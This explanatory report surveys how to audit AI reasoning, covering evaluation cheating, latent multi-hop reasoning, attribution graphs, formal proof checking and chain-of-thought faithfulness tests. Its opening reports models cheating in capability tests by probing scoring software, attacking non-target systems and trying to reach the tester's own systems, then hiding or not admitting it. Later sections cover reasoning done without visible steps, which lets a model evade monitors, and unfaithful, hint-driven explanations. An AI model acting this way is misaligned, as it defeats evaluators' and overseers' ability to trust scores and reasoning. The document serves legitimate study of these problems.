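
A model can also get credit for a new problem without solving it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found cheating in all its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. The detailed results come from cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system.

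Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. In one case, AISI had mistakenly made a task unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

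AISI used another language model to look for cheating, and treats the results as a lower bound because this monitor can miss cases. Asking the tested models was not a reliable alternative, because they did not always admit to their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating either.

AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results AISI has published. But according to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

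The risk is much smaller when a model answers a logic problem in text, without tools, because it has little to exploit. Once a model can run code, the tester has to keep the answer key and the scoring program out of its reach and read the transcripts. Even permitted tools can change what the score measures. A model that writes a short program for the Tower of Hanoi may get every move right without working through the steps itself. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for this reason.

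A tester can also include a few puzzles that have no solution, such as River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three. The correct response is that the puzzle is impossible. If the scoring program records a successful crossing, either the program is faulty or the model has tampered with it.

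## Following an unwritten inference inside the network

Saparov and He could see where InstructGPT's proofs went wrong because the model had written out its steps. A model that answers at once leaves no steps to check. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country that contains the Grandvalira ski resort, and the model outputs only "Andorra la Vella". The output doesn't show whether the model combined two stored facts, that Grandvalira is in Andorra and that Andorra's capital is Andorra la Vella, or recalled a travel page that mentions the resort and the city together.

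### The two-hop test and its main confound

Researchers call this a two-hop question, because answering it takes two separately stored facts. The item that links the facts, here the country of Andorra, is the bridge, and the question does not name it. A tester first asks about each fact separately, so that missing knowledge does not count as a failure to combine. Press and colleagues call the failures that remain the compositionality gap:

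gap = (combined questions answered wrongly despite knowing both facts) / (combined questions where the model knows both facts).

If a model knows both facts for 200 questions and gets 120 of the combined questions right, the gap is 80/200, or 40%.

A small gap does not prove that the model combines facts, because the combined fact may occur in the training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" by first identifying the year as 1984. It could also give that answer because the actress's name and "United States" often appeared together in its training documents, or guess a country that is often the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose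 first and last items might have appeared together in training.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that this kind of filtering is hard to do across an entire training corpus, so they used invented facts instead.

### Training models on invented facts

Their facts came in 693 chains of two, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on both facts in every chain. The two facts appeared in separate documents, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the chains, the training also included a combined question, in the form "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine such facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains. No text connected the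 first person with the city in these chains, so a model could beat chance only by putting the two facts together.

All four models learned the individual facts and could generally combine them if allowed to write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also looked for partial learning in the probabilities that the two open models gave to each answer. The right city got about as much probability as a city taken from another question.

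One possible reason is the order of the layers. A text passes through the layers once, so a model that retrieves "Hay" at layer 20 cannot then use a fact about Hay that it stores at layer 10. If facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone would leave accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy stayed at chance. Extra training that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10 did not help either.

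The model did better when the two facts appeared together, in one training document or in the prompt. The training result is weak evidence of inference, because a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can teach the model a direct link between them. With both facts in the prompt, the model still has to combine them, but it does not have to retrieve either from memory.

The clearest positive result came from combining invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked who created Nadia's favorite language. The model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, but Nadia does not exist, so no earlier document could link her to him. Across 17 sets of facts, the model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing any steps. It could supply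 the real fact only about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. This shows that a fairly small model can sometimes combine facts without writing out its reasoning. The researchers were surprised that the same model fails when both facts are invented, and this result does not explain why.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests a partial explanation. In its experiments, models handled new two-hop questions reliably when the second step stayed within the range of their training, and failed when it did not, even if they knew the fact involved. Scala's creator probably appears in many contexts in a model's training data, whereas Hay's birthplace appears only in one narrow set of exercises. Balesni and colleagues similarly speculate that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to represent Hay in a form suited to outputting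 the name, which may be the wrong form for looking up another fact.

### How much newer models can do without writing

Real facts can also give a fairly clean test if the combination is unusual enough. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. Few documents are likely to discuss him together with rubidium. A model that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score below 5%.

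| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Progress was also uneven, since Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5.

For the Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scores, Greenblatt appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to each question. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but each extra token gives the model another set of activations to compute with. Without them, Gemini's scores were 46% and 18%. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its reply to discourage reasoning and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes used hidden reasoning.

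Much of the difficulty seems to come from retrieving facts in sequence. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three links without error and chains of four links more than 75% of the time.

Scale also appears to matter. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, published in November 2026, Allen-Zhu asked models for a person's year of birth when the answer depended on an intermediate person. Only the largest models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% accuracy, and most of the others scored close to chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the large models' advantage.

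AISI measured how hard a maths problem models can solve with no written working. The measurement is part of Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a wider study of how easily monitors can catch misbehaving AI systems. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how long the problems would take people, not how long the models took.

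*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives a similar result for a broader set of tasks. It estimates how long a task can take people before Astra's chance of solving it without written reasoning falls to 50%. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. A forecast based on the same tasks, with data up to April 2026, had suggested that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require sequential steps, including chains of lookups.

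These minutes are hard to convert into steps of inference, because a student may spend most of the 40 minutes searching for an approach that a model recognises immediately from similar problems. The figures measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading that reasoning. The two-hop questions are a better test for telling inference from recall, because their design limits what the model could have recalled.

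Changes in how developers build models may explain some of the improvement. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing if they start out better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture also help. Astra reportedly runs part of its network in a loop (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts*, 2026). Looping could ease the problem with the order of the layers, because a second pass through layer 10 can use what layer 20 retrieved on the first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also proposes looping, so that the model retrieves the bridge in the form it needs for the next lookup. None of this establishes that looping caused Astra's results.

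### Borrowing activations from written reasoning

If a model fails to answer at once but succeeds after writing out its reasoning, something in its activations must have changed. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used patching to look for this change. They gave two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the questions from 25 tasks under two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the answer. They then copied activations from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the end of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue. On average, about 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's led to the right answer.

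For each question, they averaged the activations that had worked, c⁺, and those that had failed, c⁻. They then turned the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point in the direction of

c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

without changing its length. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, which was well above the 69% it reached by writing out its reasoning. Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for written reasoning. The method even worked on 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong under both prompts.

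Sorting the activations into successes and failures requires the answer key, so the result does not show that the answer-only run had nearly worked out the answer. On a true-or-false question whose answer is "true", the activations that worked are the ones that made the model output "true", so their average may do little more than push the model towards that word. Turning the activation towards c⁻ instead cut Llama's accuracy to 9%, as one would expect if the averages carried particular answers. Directions averaged over a whole task did not help, and neither did an attempt to predict a question's direction from the answer-only prompt.

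Llama did not always answer immediately after the change. On the school-level word problems in GSM8K, it wrote 39 tokens on average, including intermediate sums. This makes it less plausible that the change simply pushed the model towards an answer in arithmetic, but it also means that the model still wrote out some of its reasoning. A good control would be to build a direction for a wrong answer in the same way. If that direction produced the wrong answer just as reliably, the method would be transferring answers rather than revealing inferences.

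### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a more direct attempt to see the intermediate steps. It shows which internal components influenced which others, and by how much, when the model produced a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*.

The first step is to replace parts of the network with components that people can read. The small neural network in each layer consists of neurons, simple units that each compute one number. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute made of other units, which they call features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of the small networks at that layer and later ones. Training minimises

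(error in copying the networks' outputs) + λ × (penalty for active features),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps nearly all features at zero on any given token, which tends to make the active ones easier to interpret. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, so one that responds to text about Texas gets the label "Texas".

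Next, they run the substitute on one prompt and compute the influences. To make its output match the original model's exactly, they add error terms that supply whatever the features missed. They also hold fixed the positions from which attention copies information. After that, the direct influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t).

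The influences on t add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Dallas" has an activity of 2 and its weight to "Texas" is 0.6, so its influence is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If a feature for "state" adds 0.3 and the error terms subtract 0.1, the total input to "Texas" is 1.4, most of it from "Dallas".

Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections, so a program prunes the graph. It converts the influences into shares of each component's input and multiplies the shares along every path to the output. If "Dallas" supplied 80% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplied half of the input to "Austin", the path would count for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Removing the least important components usually cuts the total number by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features by hand.

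The graph describes the substitute model, which may work differently from the original. The last step is therefore to suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote the output "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses this two-step route.

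The effects of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left "Texas" almost unchanged.

The best evidence that the model takes two steps came from swapping one state for another. The researchers took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed "Texas". The model output "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. The model must have a step that takes a state and returns its capital, and that step worked on a state the prompt did not mention. This meets an important part of the definition of inference, which is that the rule should work equally well on other premises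 of the same form. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required stronger activation, so the step may be partly specialised for states.

For this prompt, then, the model both infers the answer and recalls it, because the two-step route and the shortcut operate together. How much each contributes may vary from one prompt to the next. The two-step route seems to extend beyond one model. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a tool for describing attribution graphs automatically, notes that Arora and colleagues found a very similar route in Llama 3.1 8B.

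The steps in a graph need not resemble the procedure a person would use. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the sum while others look up the fact that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Hardly any features represent the complete answer until the last layers. The model reuses these partial rules for other numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues found some of the same features active in quite different texts that also require addition. An auditor who looked only for the carrying method taught in schools would miss these features.

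### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas example is a selected success. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these accounts covered only a small part of what the model was doing. A trained researcher needed one to two hours to understand a graph's overall picture, and testing it could take longer. At that rate, reading 1,000 graphs would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours and produce about 250 satisfying accounts. *ADAG* groups and labels components automatically to reduce this labour, but a labelled graph may still be uninformative.

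The substitute also makes errors. Without error terms to correct it, the best substitute for a smaller 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was at least 80% confident. For Haiku, the normalised error in copying the networks' outputs was 21.7%. The error terms correct these errors for any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them, so a step that passes through them remains unexplained.

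The substitute can match the network's output exactly and still work differently. On a prompt pairing Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with a blank, Ameisen and colleagues compared their usual features with ones that each contribute to only one layer. The single-layer features showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" strengthening each other over several layers. The usual features compressed this into a much shorter path, which hid the interaction. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on the other in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first on the activity of the second. The graph is therefore a good guide to which interventions to try, but the interventions still have to be run.

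The original graphs also didn't explain why attention copied information from one word rather than another. They could show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not what caused attention to copy it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added this to the graphs by explaining attention through pairs of interacting features.

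In an audit, these gaps make a negative result much weaker evidence than a positive one. The Sacramento swap is good evidence that a two-step route exists. If a graph showed no such route, the model might still have used one that ran through the error terms or through features the researchers failed to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues think the same applies to safety, where a failure to find anything worrying should count for very little.

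### Features or neurons

Researchers accept the errors of a substitute because they have long thought that a network's own neurons are too hard to read. On the standard account, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts. Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with features, and features did much better on every measure they used, including how easily people could interpret them and how much of the model's behaviour they explained.

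Two publications from late 2026 have reopened the question. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimates that, if positive and negative activations count separately, about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

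These findings conflict less with the 2025 comparison than they seem to. A neuron may serve different concepts in different texts but have only one role in any single prompt, and an attribution graph covers only one prompt. The 2025 test also set every neuron below a chosen threshold to zero. A threshold above zero would have discarded all negative activations, which Cammarata treats as separate and meaningful. The comparison may therefore have underestimated neurons.

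Neurons would have an advantage for auditing because they are parts of the model itself. A graph that kept all of them would need no trained substitute, and so no error terms to correct for one. It would probably be longer and harder to follow, since one feature can replace a chain of similar units in successive layers. *ADAG* describes a "Dallas Texas" group in terms of its individual neurons, which is some evidence that neurons can capture the Dallas example. A direct comparison would repeat the Texas-to-California swap on many pairs of states, with features and with neurons, and count how often the model outputs the new state's capital.

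## Checking a derivation with a proof checker

Finding an inference inside a network takes hours of expert work and often fails. An auditor who only needs to know whether a conclusion follows from its premises can instead ask the model to write its derivation in a formal language, then run it through a proof checker. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Whether the derivation is valid doesn't depend on how the model found it, whether by trial and error or in a textbook. The auditor has to trust the checker instead of the model, but the checker is a far smaller program whose rules people can read.

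### The Andorra example in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, with a built-in checker. The Andorra argument takes eight lines:

```
axiom Place : Type
axiom Country : Place → Prop
axiom HasBorders : Place → Prop
axiom andorra : Place
axiom countries_have_borders : ∀ x : Place, Country x → HasBorders x
axiom andorra_is_country : Country andorra
theorem andorra_has_borders : HasBorders andorra :=
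  countries_have_borders andorra andorra_is_country
```

The first four lines introduce a collection of places, two properties that a place may have, and one particular place. The next two lines state the premises. The line beginning with `theorem` states the conclusion, and the last line is the proof.

In Lean, a proof of "if P, then Q" works like a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. The first premise gives such a function for every place. Applied to `andorra`, it takes a proof that Andorra is a country, which the second premise supplies, and returns a proof that Andorra has borders. The checker compares this result with the stated conclusion and accepts the proof because they match. If the model had supplied a proof that Portugal is a country, the checker would have rejected the derivation, even though the conclusion is true. Replacing `Country` with `Wumpus` throughout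 would not change the result, because the checker tests only the form of the argument.

The auditor should write the premises and the conclusion and leave only the last line to the model. Otherwise the model could add `HasBorders andorra` as a premise and cite that as its proof. Even in that last line, the model could write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which triggers only a warning. The command `#print axioms andorra_has_borders` lists everything the proof assumes, including any added premise or use of `sorry`.

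### Bugs in the checker

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted component, the kernel, which has to check every proof. In July 2026 the kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, reports that three days later another user reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

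Nanoda, a separate checker by a different programmer, had also accepted the false proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. But de Moura points out that Nanoda accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed in a newer version, so the proof had to exploit two separate bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it contained code copied from the faulty part. A second checker therefore makes a false proof harder to construct if it is up to date and does not share code with the first.

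Breitner has since supervised Claude in building con-leche, a checker for Lean that has been proved consistent, meaning that it cannot accept a contradiction. Relying on con-leche still requires trusting the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, and the proof's assumption that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura also warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the compiler used to build con-leche could contain bugs. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

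### What AI systems have proved

The longest proof that AI systems have put through a checker is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a 43.1-million-line version in Lean.

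*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and many small slips. The most serious problem concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which they had to take a different route. Experts had relied on these arguments for decades, so the checker was stricter than human review had been.

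Very long proofs are hard even to run. Udinmwen reports that Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, 2026). The mathematician who runs the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, tried to check the proof but ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

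Verifying software is a more practical use of proof checkers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since there are about 10²⁴¹ inputs of just 100 bytes. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes for 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

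The project used Rocq, another proof checker, and produced about 180 million lines of proof (OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026)). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The property was easy to state, which helped. "This program does not crash" means much the same for every library, and the project generated the formal statements automatically from the existing tests.

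### SWE-Proof: proofs for ordinary bug reports

Most requests to programmers are harder to state formally. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that the AI agent never sees. For every issue, the researchers' pipeline used AI to write a specification, a formal statement of what the corrected code should do. The pipeline then wrote a version of the developers' fix and a proof that this version meets the specification.

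They then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8 with varying amounts of help. The ranges below cover three verification tools, including Lean.

| What the model received | Issues whose hidden tests it passed |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue, the code and the places that need changing | 88.2% |
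| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification also shows which places need changing, so the fairest comparison is with the third row. Against that row, the specification still added 6.9 percentage points on average. Having the model write its own specification did not help.

Passing the hidden tests was also weaker evidence of a correct fix than it seemed. AI auditors looked for inputs on which the model's unaided fixes behaved differently from the developers' fixes. They found such inputs for nearly a third of the fixes that had passed, which lowered the share of the 500 issues counted as fixed from 85% to 58.2%. Some of those differences may be harmless, because two acceptable fixes can treat an odd input differently.

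### When the formal statement is not what people meant

Ma and colleagues separately tested how well the model could write specifications. Only 56% passed an audit by three AI judges. The most common fault was covering too little of what the issue required (42.5% of cases), followed by ruling out correct behaviour (13%).

One rejected specification concerned Django, a framework for building websites. A visitor could crash a page by entering a year such as 1234567821345678 in a date form. The developers' fix returns the text "0-0-0" for a year that large, and the form then rejects that text as invalid. Claude's specification allowed only two results, a valid date or a "fallback", and did not specify any text. Claude wrote an implementation, and the verifier accepted it. All three judges agreed that what the specification stated was true, but they rejected it because code that returned the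 wrong text would also satisfy it.

In an earlier run, the verifier accepted the proof for a fix that failed the hidden tests. The fix, written by Claude, turned an oversized year into "1234567821345678-1-1". Claude saw this text in its own test, took it as a sign that the crash was gone, and submitted the fix. In that run, 69 of the 500 submissions had a valid proof and still failed.

Some of these failures come from missing information. The bug report, as Ma and colleagues quote it, describes the crash but does not mention "0-0-0". In another case, a report about the machine-learning library scikit-learn proposed capping a value at one, but the developers set it to infinity, a specification nobody could have derived from the report.

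Mathematicians face the same problem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena Project gives a natural-looking Lean version:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In Lean, ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little damage, because no proof of the statement will pass the checker. A statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof.

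A committee of outside experts reviewed OpenAI's 2026 proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that the formal theorem was initially slightly too weak to establish that the construction was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They write that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, but that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

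Answering that question can take a lot of reading. The definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem fill about 5,600 lines, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the theorem has a proof. If a group on the list were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But the theorem could still be proved with extra groups wrongly on the list, if it states only that every finite simple group is on it.

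Readers can also assume that a Lean file proves more than it does. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, reports that the site's owners checked their own 26 Lean files after reading the Xena Project's post and found that 13 statements on its pages had claimed more than the files proved.

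A valid formal proof may also differ from the written proof it is meant to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An AI that only has to get Lean to accept some proof can repair or replace the written argument. The theorem still holds if its formal statement is right, but readers cannot rely on the written argument.

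Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This worst-case result rules out a translator that is correct on every possible text, but it does not show how often a good translator makes mistakes on ordinary papers.

### Premises and everyday arguments

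Even when the translation is faithful, the checker doesn't test whether the premises are true. If "borders" means land borders, the first premise in the Andorra example is false, because Iceland has none. If the file also lists Iceland as a country, Lean will still accept a proof that Iceland has borders.

Software proofs also depend on premises. Anthropic's no-crash proofs assume that a mathematical model of the chip and the operating system matches the real ones. In SWE-Proof, the premises describe existing functions that the new code calls. Ma and colleagues tested each premise by running the real function on many inputs, and rejected it if any run violated it. Such testing can still miss a rare exception. Formalising more of the surrounding code reduces the number of premises. The Lean versions of the 500 issues needed three premises in total, whereas the versions for Nagini, a verifier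 for Python, needed 264.

Many everyday arguments have no agreed formal version. Suppose a chatbot advises a family against a hotel in Andorra la Vella because it is too far from the ski slopes. Before Lean could check this, someone would have to decide how far is too far and how to weigh distance against price. Two careful people could make different choices and produce valid proofs of opposite conclusions. Some programming tasks also lack a useful formal version. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 larger tasks, they could not write a useful specification for 22 of them under any of the three verifiers, mostly because those tasks only renamed or moved code.

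### Where the proof came from

A valid Lean proof shows that the answer follows from the premises, but not that the model used those premises to reach it. The model could answer "yes" about Andorra from memory and construct the proof afterwards.

Checking a proof also does not show whose ideas it uses. Douglas and colleagues complain that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier work its Yang–Mills construction depends on. A Lean file records which formal theorems each step relies on, but it may not name the researcher who thought of the overall strategy.

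The result is still strong evidence that the model can construct long, valid derivations, because nobody had written a complete proof for it to recall. Determining how much of the strategy was new requires a separate comparison with the earlier papers.

### Solvers and rule engines

Writing a complete formal proof is a lot of work for an ordinary answer. A less demanding system lets the model reason in English, translates each step into logic, and passes it to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true. For the Andorra step, the solver adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises, as Cyc did with the smiling parent, and finds that the statements cannot all be true.

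If a step is invalid, the solver can often produce a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For "all mammals are warm-blooded, whales are warm-blooded, so whales are mammals", it could produce a world where whales are warm-blooded but not mammals. A proof checker's rejection is less informative, because the conclusion might still have another proof. But a solver may run out of time before determining whether the step is valid. Two of the three tools in SWE-Proof use solvers, and Ma and colleagues note that these tools are faster than having an agent write Lean proofs but leave no way forward when the solver times out.

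Translation is again the weak point. Every step has to be translated, so errors build up over a long argument. Written reasoning also leaves out premises that seem obvious. The solver will reject a step that depends on a missing premise unless the translator adds it, and the translator may add a false premise instead.

The other design takes the deduction away from the language model altogether. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, propose using s(CASP), an open-source rule engine, as a simpler alternative to Cyc's 1,100 reasoners. The language model translates the user's question into logic and the engine's answer back into English. Unlike the Lean example, s(CASP) can handle rules with exceptions:

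```
has_land_border(X) :- country(X), not exception(X).
exception(X) :- island(X).
country(andorra).
country(iceland).
island(iceland).
```

The first line means that a country has a land border unless it is an exception, and the second makes islands exceptions. When asked whether Andorra has a land border, the engine works backwards from the question. It finds the first rule, confirms that Andorra is a country, and cannot show that Andorra is an exception, so it answers yes. For Iceland, it answers no. Like Cyc, the engine can print the steps that produced each answer, whereas a model may write a Lean proof only after answering.

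The word `not` in the first rule means only that the engine cannot show that something is an exception. If the last line were missing, the engine would conclude that Iceland has a land border. The rules also need constant refinement. Ireland, for example, is an island with a land border, so it would need an exception to the exception.

Tudor and colleagues illustrate the approach with several applications, including a chatbot that talks about films. The language model also supplied some of the chatbot's facts, for example that *Titanic* and a Batman film both have a hero who sacrifices himself for others. The engine's record would show exactly how it used such a fact to change the subject, but someone would still have to check whether the fact was true.

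## Testing whether written reasoning reflects how an answer was produced

A rule engine such as s(CASP) can print the steps that led to its answer. A reasoning model also outputs steps in its chain of thought, but nothing in its design guarantees that they describe the computation behind its answer.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure Andorra has borders. Does it?" The model writes that Andorra is a country and that countries have borders, then outputs "yes". A proof checker could confirm that these steps are valid, but not that they produced the answer, because the model may output "yes" to anything a confident user suggests. An auditor may only want to know whether the text helps an observer predict what the model will do. Anyone who had read these steps would predict "yes", regardless of what produced the answer.

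Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well a stated explanation matches what produced the answer, and "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can predict chosen properties of a model's behaviour. Nobody can look up the true cause of an answer, so most tests of faithfulness change something and observe the effect.

### Inserting a hint

In a hint test, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. The experimenter then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

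Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the right answer to every worked example was option A. When these cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options. The researchers read 426 of these arguments, and only one mentioned the cue.

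Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, shown here for a question where the hint points to option C.

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, attributed to the model, that gives C |
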